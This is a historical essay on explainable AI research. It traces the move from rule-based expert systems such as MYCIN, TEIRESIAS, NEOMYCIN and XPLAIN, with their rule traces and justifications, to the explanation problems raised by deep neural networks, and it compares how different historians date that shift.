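# Deep learning and the end of the first era of explainable AI research

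## What the claim says and how historians date the break

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the behaviour and conclusions of AI systems understandable to people. Van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation in 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that would hold their knowledge as statements in a formal language and reason from them, so that a person could follow the reasoning and change it. By the 1970s researchers had built programs that explained their own conclusions. The usual example is MYCIN, a medical program that could list the rules behind a diagnosis.

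A common account divides this history into two eras. In the first, people wrote a program's rules, and the program could explain a conclusion by reporting them. Then deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, produced systems with no written rules to report, and explanation research had to start again with different goals and methods. One version dates the break to around 2010.

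### Written rules and learned numbers

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to problems in a narrow field. That knowledge usually takes the form of rules, which are if-then statements: if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of an expert system as a knowledge base that holds the rules, an interpreter that applies them, and an interface through which a user asks questions. The program can keep a rule trace, a record of which rules it applied, in what order and for what goal. Putting this record into English produces an explanation. Expert systems are the best-known kind of symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit statements that people can read.

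*Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article for the French data protection authority, uses a toy problem to show what changes when nobody writes the rules. A programmer wants to tell photographs of cats from photographs of giraffes. She knows that giraffes have long necks, so she writes code that measures the neck as a share of the body, and she uses some labelled photographs to choose a threshold. In the invented data, the neck share is above 30% for 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats. Her program therefore answers "giraffe" above 30% and "cat" otherwise, and it is right on 93% of new photographs. The data helped to set the threshold, but the idea that necks matter came from her, and the program's answers can be explained by neck length.

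A neural network starts without that idea. It consists of simple units arranged in layers ("deep" means many layers). Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and an offset b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Training means running labelled examples through the network, measuring the error E in its answers, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size, and the offsets change in the same way. After enough rounds the network sorts the photographs well, even though nobody has programmed it to look for necks. Geoffrey Hinton's group won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network that had 60 million parameters.

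### What "black box" means

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. The term doesn't literally fit a neural network. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, points out that anyone with access to a learned model can examine every bit of it. A very patient person could work through the formula above by hand, unit by unit, and get the same answer as the machine, but still not understand why the answer is giraffe. Héder therefore prefers the term epistemic opacity, because the gap is in the investigator's understanding and more access to the machine does not close it. Preece (2018) writes in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that a trace of rules may or may not tell a reader something, while the weights of a multi-layer network are unlikely to inform anyone.

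Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, give three reasons why deep networks are hard to explain. A network's knowledge is spread over many parameters, so there is no single place to look for a particular piece of it. Its layers apply a series of nonlinear functions, so a small change in one place can interact with the rest in ways that are hard to follow. And a large network can pick up shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, mention a classifier that can mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture, a flaw that a programmer writing the rule by hand would probably have noticed.

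Opacity in Héder's sense depends on who is looking, so readable rules and unreadable networks can't be sharply separated. Beaudouin and colleagues note that the hand-written rules of expert systems grew so complex that users could not easily follow them. Berkouk and colleagues report that French public bodies often cannot explain the results of programs that merely calculate benefits by rule, because the code is decades old and programmers have added each change in the law on top of the last. But an obscure benefits rule comes from a statute, or from a civil servant who once knew what it was for, so in principle someone could find out its purpose, whereas no one ever knew what a particular weight in a network was for.

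### Explanation built in, and explanation added later

A model is interpretable by design when a person can read the model itself, as with a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a simple weighted sum. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. A common post-hoc method is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. If a list of five rules agrees with a network on 950 photographs out of 1,000, its fidelity is 95%. Fidelity measures only whether the outputs match, and the network may reach the same outputs by a process unrelated to the five rules. Faithfulness refers to whether an explanation reflects the process the model actually uses.

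Explanations can also be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single output and inputs close to the one that produced it. A post-hoc explanation can be global, as when a rule list is fitted to a whole network, although Beaudouin and colleagues use "post hoc" as a synonym for local.

Interpretability by design also does not guarantee that anyone understands the result. Stan and colleagues say that symbolic form alone is not enough, since understanding depends on how long the rules are, how many there are and what their terms mean. They nonetheless classify the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s as interpretable by design, a label applied in retrospect. According to Preece, researchers of the period did not separate transparency from post-hoc explanation, because they thought transparency was achievable for the systems they had.

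This is decent evidence for the common account. In its strongest version, while people wrote the rules, somebody knew the reasoning before the program ran. Explanation researchers only had to decide which part of the trace to show, in what words, to which reader, and with what supporting reasons. Once networks learned from data, nobody knew the reasoning beforehand, and researchers had to discover it, or some usable approximation, before they could present anything. Translating a trace doesn't help when the trace is millions of multiplications. Berkouk and colleagues come closest to arguing this in full; they call the move to learned networks a radical change in what developers can understand about their own systems. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey of explanation in AI, describes expert systems as "inherently explainable" and deep learning models as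 "largely uninterpretable".

The argument for a break is stronger for methods than for goals. Preece reports that in MYCIN's day, developers already wanted explanations to help them debug the rules, and users wanted them as grounds for trusting the output. Developers and users of neural networks want explanations too.

### The rival datings

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues give the fullest chronology in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. They divide explanation systems into three generations. The first began in the late 1970s and lasted about a decade, and its systems mostly restated rules in English. The second, under way by the mid-1980s, consisted of tutoring programs and redesigned expert systems that tried to fit an explanation to a particular user's knowledge and aims. They call the period from the early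 1990s through the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". The third generation began in the mid-2010s and is concerned largely with deep networks and other learned models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) repeats the scheme but starts the first generation in the early 1970s and the third in 2015.

"Winter" is a little strong, judging by Mueller and colleagues' own evidence. They list work from those two decades on explaining probabilistic models, tutoring systems and case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. But they say new research fell below the scale of the 1980s as fewer expert systems became established.

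Other writers draw the lines in different places, partly because they are following different things.

| Account | Older work fades | Newer work begins | What the account follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confalonieri and colleagues | After the mid-1980s | With recent successes in machine learning | Expert systems and their successors |
| Mueller and colleagues | Early 1990s | Mid-2010s | Generations of explanation systems |
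| Preece | Early 1990s | With deep learning | Surges of interest in AI |
| Stan and colleagues | 1990s and 2000s | Mid-2010s | Whether people can read the model itself |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | 1990s | 1990s for networks, with new impetus in 2018 | Transparency, from McCarthy onward |
| Beaudouin and colleagues | No date | 2016 | Demand from developers, law and industry |
| Berkouk and colleagues | No date | 2012 to 2016 | Two schools of thought about building AI |

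The disagreement over when the older work ended is narrower than it looks, because research on explaining expert systems outlasted the boom in those systems. Confalonieri and colleagues tie explanation to the fortunes of expert systems, and the mid-1980s is a sensible turning point for the boom. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached bottom around 1999, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in Communications of the ACM. The early 1990s is the better date for the end of the research. One of the two works that Confalonieri and colleagues cite for their date appeared in 1992, and Preece, like Beaudouin and colleagues, describes a project called Explainable Expert Systems that was publishing in 1991.

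Unlike the other sources, Berkouk and colleagues say the question of explaining AI results first arose in the 1990s, with the "expansion" of expert systems. But Schwalbe and Finzel say those systems were losing popularity in that decade. Berkouk and colleagues' date carries little weight because they offer no argument for it, and Preece and others document explanation research from the 1970s.

The start of the newer work is much less disputed. Beaudouin and colleagues date it to 2016 because by then deep learning researchers needed tools for their own networks, the European Union had adopted its data protection regulation, the GDPR, and industrial firms wanted explanations for safety-critical systems. Mueller and colleagues and Stan and colleagues date it more loosely to the mid-2010s.

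A break "around 2010" matches none of these dates for the end of the older work. It falls near the end of Mueller and colleagues' winter, some twenty years after research on explaining rules had declined and a few years before the new field formed. The best defence of the 2010 date relies on a broad meaning of "symbolic". Berkouk and colleagues, following the sociologist Dominique Cardon and his co-authors, count as symbolic any method in which developers build a theory of the subject into the program, including statistical techniques such as regression. By that definition, symbolic methods led image recognition until 2012. But an image classifier with hand-picked features is very different from a program that answers a doctor's questions about its rules, so the date when such classifiers lost their lead is very weak evidence of when work on explaining rules ended.

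### Decline, cause and survival

The common account combines three claims that could be true or false separately: that the rule-based work declined at a certain time, that neural networks caused the decline, and that the ideas behind the work were abandoned too.

The dates cast doubt on the causal claim. If research on explaining rules had thinned out by the early 1990s, the deep networks of 2012 came too late to have caused the decline, though earlier learned models could have. Stan and colleagues say that AI researchers largely set explanation aside in the 1990s and 2000s as they moved to neural networks and to ensembles, which pool the outputs of many smaller models. O'Reilly's practitioners' guide, *An Overview of Explainability*, dates the decline to after the arrival of neural networks in the 1980s, when researchers were trying to survive a slump in AI, but adds that they did so by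 turning to statistical techniques they considered explainable. Mueller and colleagues blame the decline of expert systems and a general doubt that AI could produce useful tools, an explanation that doesn't require neural networks.

Beaudouin and colleagues even reverse the causation, arguing that the difficulty of explaining neural networks contributed to the decline of machine-learning research during the slumps known as AI winters. They cite Gerald Peterson, who warned in 1993 that networks would not be used in critical applications until people trusted them, and that trust required understanding their inner workings. Schwalbe and Finzel date the first methods for making networks' decisions transparent to the 1990s. People were therefore already concerned about explaining networks, and working on ways to do it, about two decades before the ImageNet result.

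The disagreement over whether the earlier work survived is subtler. Preece thinks the fundamental problems are old and that the earlier research offers usable ways to solve them, which requires that someone remembered it. Mueller and colleagues expect the builders of third-generation systems to relearn many of the first generation's lessons, which suggests that those lessons were lost. A fall in the number of publications is compatible with either view.

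## The 1970s: explanations that report the rules used

Much of what the first generation learned about explanation came from MYCIN, a program that physicians and computer scientists at Stanford University began planning in 1972. MYCIN advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. A doctor answered its typed questions about a patient, and the program listed the bacteria most likely to be responsible and recommended a treatment. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects nearly a decade of the group's experiments and includes enough of the actual rules and typescripts for a reader to follow the program step by step.

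### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, which AI researchers call production rules. One short rule, RULE009, concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism is Neisseria if it is round and gram-negative (the gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups).

The program applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working back from a goal to the evidence. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity and tried them in turn. If a rule depended on another fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and the program looked up the rules for that goal. If no rule could establish the fact, the program asked the doctor. So almost every question in a consultation arose because a particular rule depended on the answer.

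Medical rules are rarely certain, and each one carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). The factor stated how far to believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true. A doubtful premise weakened the rule in proportion: a rule of strength 0.8 whose premise stood at 0.5 contributed 0.4. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

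x + y(1 − x)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the rule worth 0.5 closes half the gap between 0.6 and full certainty. The order of the rules does not matter, and the total never exceeds 1. The designers first tried to treat these numbers as probabilities but gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading, as they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book.

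### One consultation, with WHY and HOW

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a MYCIN consultation about a bacterium labelled ORGANISM-1. MYCIN is using RULE037, which applies if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The rule assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes E. coli, and 0.1 to the conclusion that it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

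By question 15 the chain of goals looks like this:

- What is the identity of ORGANISM-1? RULE003 can help, given the organism's category.
  - What is its category? RULE037 can help, given the four facts above.
    - Did the patient catch the infection in hospital? No rule answers this, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program restates the question in full, since "why" could mean several things, and then goes one step up the chain of reasoning. It prints the current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, followed by the three conditions of RULE037 that already hold, the one still undecided, and the conclusion with its certainty factor of 0.8. The doctor can see that a "no" would satisfy the last condition. A second WHY goes up another step and shows that MYCIN will use the category to find the organism's identity, by applying RULE003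 to compare ORGANISM-1 with the known members of that category.

HOW follows the chain down towards the evidence. Every line of an explanation has a number, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to learn how MYCIN established line 1.3, that the organism is facultative. The program replies that RULE027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, which means growing without oxygen. The chain ends at facts the doctor typed in, so HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, returns "You said so" and a reference to question 11.

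The WHY and HOW commands both read from what Scott and colleagues call the history tree. As MYCIN ran, it stored in this tree each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, whether each rule succeeded, and the reason for any failure. WHY moves up the tree, and HOW moves down it.

Long chains of rules made explanations tedious because some steps are trivial. RULE140 concludes that a gram-positive rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. Randall Davis, who had expanded the explanation commands as a doctoral student, describes a remedy in a draft book chapter, *Explanation* (1980). He gave each rule a length of −log(CF), where CF is its certainty factor. A rule with a factor of 1, typically a definition, has length zero, and a rule with a factor of 0.2 has length 1.6 in natural logarithms. The program scaled the total distance to the top goal to 10, so typing WHY 4 covered about two-fifths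 of it in one answer. Davis admits that the measure has no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities. A more important problem is that it ignores what the user already knows, so two rules with equal factors count as equally informative even if the doctor learned one of them in medical school.

### Questions in English

Doctors could use WHY and HOW during a consultation. A separate module, the general question answerer, accepted typed English questions during or after the session. Its handling of English was crude, as Scott and colleagues acknowledge. It replaced the words of a question with standard synonyms from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, then matched the result against some 50 patterns to identify the type of question. It used keywords to identify the medical facts the question concerned. A routine written for that type of question then searched the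 rules or the history tree for an answer.

This was enough to answer some useful questions. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that ORGANISM-1 was E. coli, the program listed its sources with a running total. The doctor's suggestion had counted for 0.3, and three rules had raised this to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. Users could also ask why something had not happened. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program answered that only RULE033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus. That rule required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

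### Debugging came first

Accounts differ on how early the group cared about explanation. Scott and colleagues write that the explanation system was part of MYCIN's original design and was meant to make the program's decisions acceptable, justifiable and instructive. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by the editors of the 1984 book, calls it misleading to present explanation as a primary focus at the start, and says the editors can't recall when anyone first put the idea into words.

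The history of the commands supports the editors' view. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN for his doctorate, added a command called RULE to help him find bugs. It displayed the LISP code of the rule that had prompted the current question. At a weekly meeting the group agreed that an English version would also help physicians, and they wrote a translator. The translated rule was the only explanation MYCIN offered when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973. In the same year G. Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay arguing that experts could not use and improve a medical program unless it explained its actions in terms they understood. The essay impressed the Stanford group. Davis then turned RULE into WHY, built the history tree and added HOW.

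Davis's larger aim was to let medical experts correct MYCIN without a programmer, using his program TEIRESIAS as the intermediary. He notes in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that the program is named after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*. Explanation had to come before correction because experts needed to see what MYCIN already contained to tell what was missing.

In a demonstration from November 1976, MYCIN considers a 34-year-old man with a blood infection and lists E. coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa as possible causes. The user objects to Pseudomonas. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which gives Pseudomonas a certainty of 0.3 when an organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod of unknown category. The user types HOW to find out why the category is unknown, and learns that MYCIN tried two rules for determining it without success. One required an infection caught in hospital,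 and the other required, among other things, meningitis in a baby of about two months or less. Neither fits this patient. The user concludes that the program lacks a rule for cases like this one, and TEIRESIAS prompts him to type one in.

The demonstration is weak evidence that experts could repair programs this way. Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and he was apparently also the user, since the program's greeting in the typescript is addressed to "Dr. Davis". But the demonstration does show why a trace suits debugging so well. The user got from a wrong answer to a gap in the rules with a few short commands, and each reply narrowed down where the gap could be.

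### What physicians wanted

Builders could use explanations to fix a program, but the project also needed doctors to accept it. A doctor is morally and legally responsible for a treatment, so the editors of the 1984 book argued that doctors had to understand a recommendation, and sometimes hear arguments for it, before acting on it. The group also hoped that users would learn medicine from the explanations.

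Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, tested the intuition about acceptance with a questionnaire, which they published in 1981. They had replies from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980, and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors who had not. (The editors' chapter puts the total at 200, but the survey's own count is 146.) Respondents rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should do, on a scale where −2 meant strong disagreement and +2 strong agreement. Some of the mean ratings were:

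| A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
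| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first by a clear margin, and it also ranked first among 29 non-physicians who had signed up for the course. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if the program was accurate.

The ratings do not support so strong a claim, because nobody asked the respondents to choose between an accurate program and one that explained itself. The negative rating for "never make an incorrect diagnosis" probably means that doctors did not demand perfection, which they did not expect of human consultants either. The sample was also local, and more than half of the respondents had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, though in their recommendations they see no reason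 to expect very different results from a national survey. They asked whether programs should explain their decisions, but did not show respondents a MYCIN trace and ask whether it was an adequate explanation.

### Why a rule trace is faithful

MYCIN's explanations were faithful to its reasoning with little extra work, because the program used the same rules to reason and to explain. In RULE009, the LISP expression (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) tests whether the organism is gram-negative. The explanation program translated that expression into a clause about the gram stain, using a template attached to SAME. The rules drew on only 60 such building blocks, so a template for each was enough to translate any rule, including those that experts added later. If someone changed the 0.8 in RULE009 to 0.6, both the reasoning and the explanation changed. The explanations did not rely on a surrogate model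 that might have misrepresented the reasoning. When a language model writes out reasoning before its answer, that text is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached the answer.

But faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a log of a neural network's multiplications would be faithful too. MYCIN's log was also readable, because specialists had written the rules in steps that made sense to other specialists. Davis assumed in *Explanation* that replaying a program's steps explains its behaviour only if the steps are the right size, and he doubted that the approach would work for programs that mainly calculate. He wrote that replaying the arithmetic behind a complex electrical network would explain little of the reasoning, and he had similar doubts about medical programs that computed probabilities by Bayes' theorem. He also thought that builders could not add explanation to a finished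 system and had to choose a method of reasoning that allowed it. Neural networks later proved more accurate, but they did not meet this condition.

Even so, the trace did not cover some of MYCIN's behaviour. The procedure for choosing drugs tried to cover all the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects, but much of it was complicated LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not explain. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine, and a user who typed WHY at that point could get a puzzling answer. Some rule authors had also arranged a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would pursue certain facts first, but the program did not record which rules these were.

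MYCIN's explanations were less certain to be accurate when they described how it chose and applied rules than when they showed the rules themselves. Davis and his colleagues had written their own understanding of that process into the explanation routines by hand, so almost any change to the process meant rewriting the routines. If a programmer forgot to do this, the explanations would describe a procedure that MYCIN no longer followed. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) reasonably called MYCIN's responses an accurate description of a portion of its reasoning.

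When an explanation could not be both accurate and easy to understand, Davis chose accuracy. He mentioned the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and to hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. He resisted it because an explanation that made the program look better than it was would have been useless for finding bugs.

### What the rules left out

Davis also describes a question that MYCIN could not answer. One version of RULE050 gives weak support (0.2) to Pseudomonas when a patient catches a gram-negative, facultative rod in hospital. WHY displays this rule, but a newcomer might then want to know why the rule is true. The reason is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, and MYCIN contained no statement of that fact. The expert who wrote the rule presumably knew it but did not need to write it down, since the rule worked without it.

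The justification is missing here, meaning the domain knowledge that explains why a rule is sound. A more detailed trace of MYCIN's computation would not have supplied it, because the fact about hospitals played no part in that computation. Wallis and Shortliffe observe that the rules often omitted underlying causes because the people who wrote them had designed them for efficiency. Davis had pointed out the lack of justifications in his 1976 thesis, according to Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, and Clancey later made that gap central to his own critique of MYCIN.

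How much the gap mattered depended on the reader. An expert repairing the rules could supply the reason from memory, so a bare trace was often enough. A physician from another specialty might not know it, and a student almost certainly wouldn't. Gilbert (1989) reviewed the work that followed in *Explanation and dialogue* and judged that edited traces had helped people debug knowledge bases but were of limited value to most users.

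## 1983 to 1995: from reporting rules to justifying them

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, used its rules and explanation commands in GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students. The group expected this to be routine engineering, because the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain its steps with a trace of its rules. Clancey writes that it was surprising how little those explanations could accomplish for a student. He published his analysis of why they fell short in 1983.

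### A rule without its reason

His best-known example is the tetracycline rule, which says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that this rule had puzzled him since April 1975, a few months after he joined the project. He understood all the words but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

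The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. MYCIN contained none of this, as with RULE050 and hospital infections.

Clancey doubted that the experts had gone through this reasoning and left it out when they wrote the rule. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The steps between tetracycline and black teeth are the same for every child, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them, but a student does, partly because a rule is easier to remember with a reason. Knowing the reason also helps a doctor judge when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would not, black teeth may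 be acceptable.

Some rules can be justified just by citing a definition, the properties that identify an organism, or an everyday fact, such as that male patients aren't pregnant. Causal rules are harder to justify because the explanation has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey argued that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already knows, which is often a more general idea rather than a finer detail. One MYCIN rule says that a white blood cell count below 2.5 points to E. coli, Pseudomonas or Klebsiella. A student can understand the rule after learning that a low count means weak defences, that people with weak defences catch infections from bacteria already living in the body, and that these three are among those bacteria. MYCIN's rule went directly from the blood count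 to the names of the bacteria, and the knowledge base didn't even state that E. coli is a bacterium.

Clancey wrote a demonstration program that supplied some of this background for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It presented the evidence in each rule as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it explained that alcoholics can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weak defences.

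MYCIN had reached its conclusions without these justifications, and Clancey did not think it should have reasoned through them step by step. Doctors can't directly confirm many of the steps in an infection and have to assume them, so a program that tried to establish each one would diagnose inefficiently. Unlike a trace, Clancey's justifications were therefore a separate body of knowledge that someone had to write and keep consistent with the rules.

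### Strategy hidden in the order of conditions

Teaching with MYCIN also exposed a problem with the order of its questions. The alcoholism rule, RULE535, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is weak evidence for two species of bacteria. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN worked from top to bottom, trying to establish each one in turn. The conditions about meningitis, the available evidence and bacterial type make the program settle the general diagnosis before it considers particular bacteria. The age condition prevents it from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. Only the condition about alcoholism is medical evidence for the two species. A trace prints all five in the same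 form, so a student can't tell the medical evidence from the conditions that control what the program asks and when.

In one consultation MYCIN asked about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns, in that order. The questions followed no plan, although a student would naturally look for one. MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them. It asked about alcohol before steroids because RULE535 comes before RULE543.

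MYCIN did follow a sensible high-level plan. It determined whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. Nobody had written this plan down explicitly, so Clancey had to recover it by drawing the tree of goals that the rules produced. He concluded that an explanation needs three kinds of knowledge besides the rules: strategy, which orders the goals; structure, which consists of the classifications that a strategy refers to, such as common and unusual causes of a disease; and support, which justifies a rule.

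Randall Davis had earlier given MYCIN some meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first. One applied to a pelvic abscess and put rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The meta-rule did not include the reasons for this order, which are the principle that doctors consider common causes first and the fact that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic abscesses more often than gram-positive rods do.

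Clancey and a colleague separated medical facts from diagnostic strategy in NEOMYCIN, a new system built from MYCIN's rules. They put the facts into explicit classifications of diseases and symptoms, with labels such as "unusual causes", and the strategy into general meta-rules that mention only the labels. One meta-rule directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis, and it comes after the meta-rule for common causes. For bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the unusual causes, finds gram-negative rods, and adds them to its list. A low white cell count would be evidence for these bacteria, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient's defences are weak, as a physician would. NEOMYCIN could explain a question by its place in a general plan, and a later explanation program used this to answer "why" and "how" questions about strategy.

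The conversion took many hours of work with the original rule writers to establish what each condition was for. Some strategy remained implicit even then, because the order of the meta-rules reflected unexplained preferences. NEOMYCIN could explain why a question came when it did, but it still lacked the support knowledge that justified its rules, such as the fact that tetracycline can blacken children's teeth. Clancey also compared several other expert systems of the time and found that none of them recorded support knowledge.

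### XPLAIN and the saved derivation

William Swartout found the same gap in a program for dosing digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much larger than the effective one, and patients differ in sensitivity. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT, reduced the dose for patients with conditions that increase sensitivity. Its explanations were English translations of its code. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, the explanation was that the program had set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, objected that a doctor would learn from this about the program's record-keeping, but not that excess calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely.

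Swartout had some evidence about what people wanted to know. In the spring of 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the Advisor and say any questions aloud, and he answered them himself. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which a translation of the code can answer. Others wanted a justification, such as one who asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's own questions confused some users, who were unsure, for example, whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal. The trial was informal, and Swartout did not try to count the answers.

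According to Swartout, the justifications were missing because programmers use medical reasons to write a program, but the program can run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. If a computer wrote the program, it could also record the reasons used to write it.

XPLAIN does this with two bodies of knowledge that people write by hand. The domain model holds facts, mostly about what causes what. The domain principles are general methods for acting on such facts. An automatic programmer, called the Writer, combines them into a consulting program:

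1. The Writer starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a domain principle that serves this goal. The principle says to look for any condition that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has that condition.
3. It searches the domain model for conditions that fit. High calcium and low potassium both do. Each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, as excess digitalis does too, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm.
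4. It writes a piece of program for each condition: if calcium is high, reduce the dose, and if potassium is low, reduce the dose.
5. It works out what should happen when a patient has both. According to the domain model, neither condition causes the other and their effects add up, so the Writer applies both reductions in turn. It also requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number between 0 and 1. With factors a and b, a dose D becomes abD, which can never be negative, whereas two subtractions might take it below zero.
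6. It goes on until only basic operations remain, and saves the whole tree of goals along with the facts and principles it used at each step.

When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level, the doctor can type "why". The explanation routine finds the question's place in the saved tree and gives the explanation that the system is anticipating toxicity, that low potassium and excess digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart, and that the system will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks "why" about calcium, the reply is shorter and draws an analogy with potassium. Record-keeping steps are labeled so that they are left out of explanations for doctors, though programmers can still see them. For one patient whose calcium was 13, above a threshold of 11, the program could also show the arithmetic, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

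The consulting program never uses the causal facts while it advises a doctor. But the Writer used them to determine what the program would do, so the justification gives the actual reason for that part of the code. This is more reliable than having a programmer attach medical text to each step, since the programmer may later change the step and forget to update the text.

Writing the reasons down also uncovered a mistake. The old Advisor had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as one more condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, and it multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to derive this adjustment, he found that myxedema did not add to the effects of the other conditions, as the test required. The medical literature showed that the disease instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The dose still has to account for myxedema,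 but through a different calculation.

XPLAIN covered major portions of the Advisor, but not yet the routines for judging whether the drug was helping. It could not explain the tests in step 5, although whether two conditions have additive effects is a medical question. Swartout printed old and new explanations side by side to show the improvement. The new ones clearly read better, but he reports no test with doctors. The method also works only if someone can state the causes and the principles. Swartout argued that this was not an extra burden, because any explanation based on an understanding of the program would need much the same knowledge.

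### Explanation as dialogue

At the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, Swartout's approach grew into the Explainable Expert Systems project, or EES, a framework for building expert systems that already contained the knowledge needed for explanations. He and his colleague Johanna Moore called the assumption that a program has explained itself once it has restated its steps the "recap as explanation" myth. A recap leaves out the justification, as the tetracycline rule shows. It also follows the order the computer needed, and it is the same for every user. Wallis and Shortliffe had already built a prototype in 1981 that fitted causal explanations to the type of user. The EES group went further and asked what should happen when the user doesn't understand the explanation.

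*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) draws on studies of human dialogue, which found that people who seek advice often don't understand the first answer and that they ask follow-up questions. In MYCIN, typing WHY a second time did not clarify the first answer. EES instead plans what to say. It starts from an intended effect on the user, such as knowing a concept or deciding to do something, and chooses among strategies for producing that effect.

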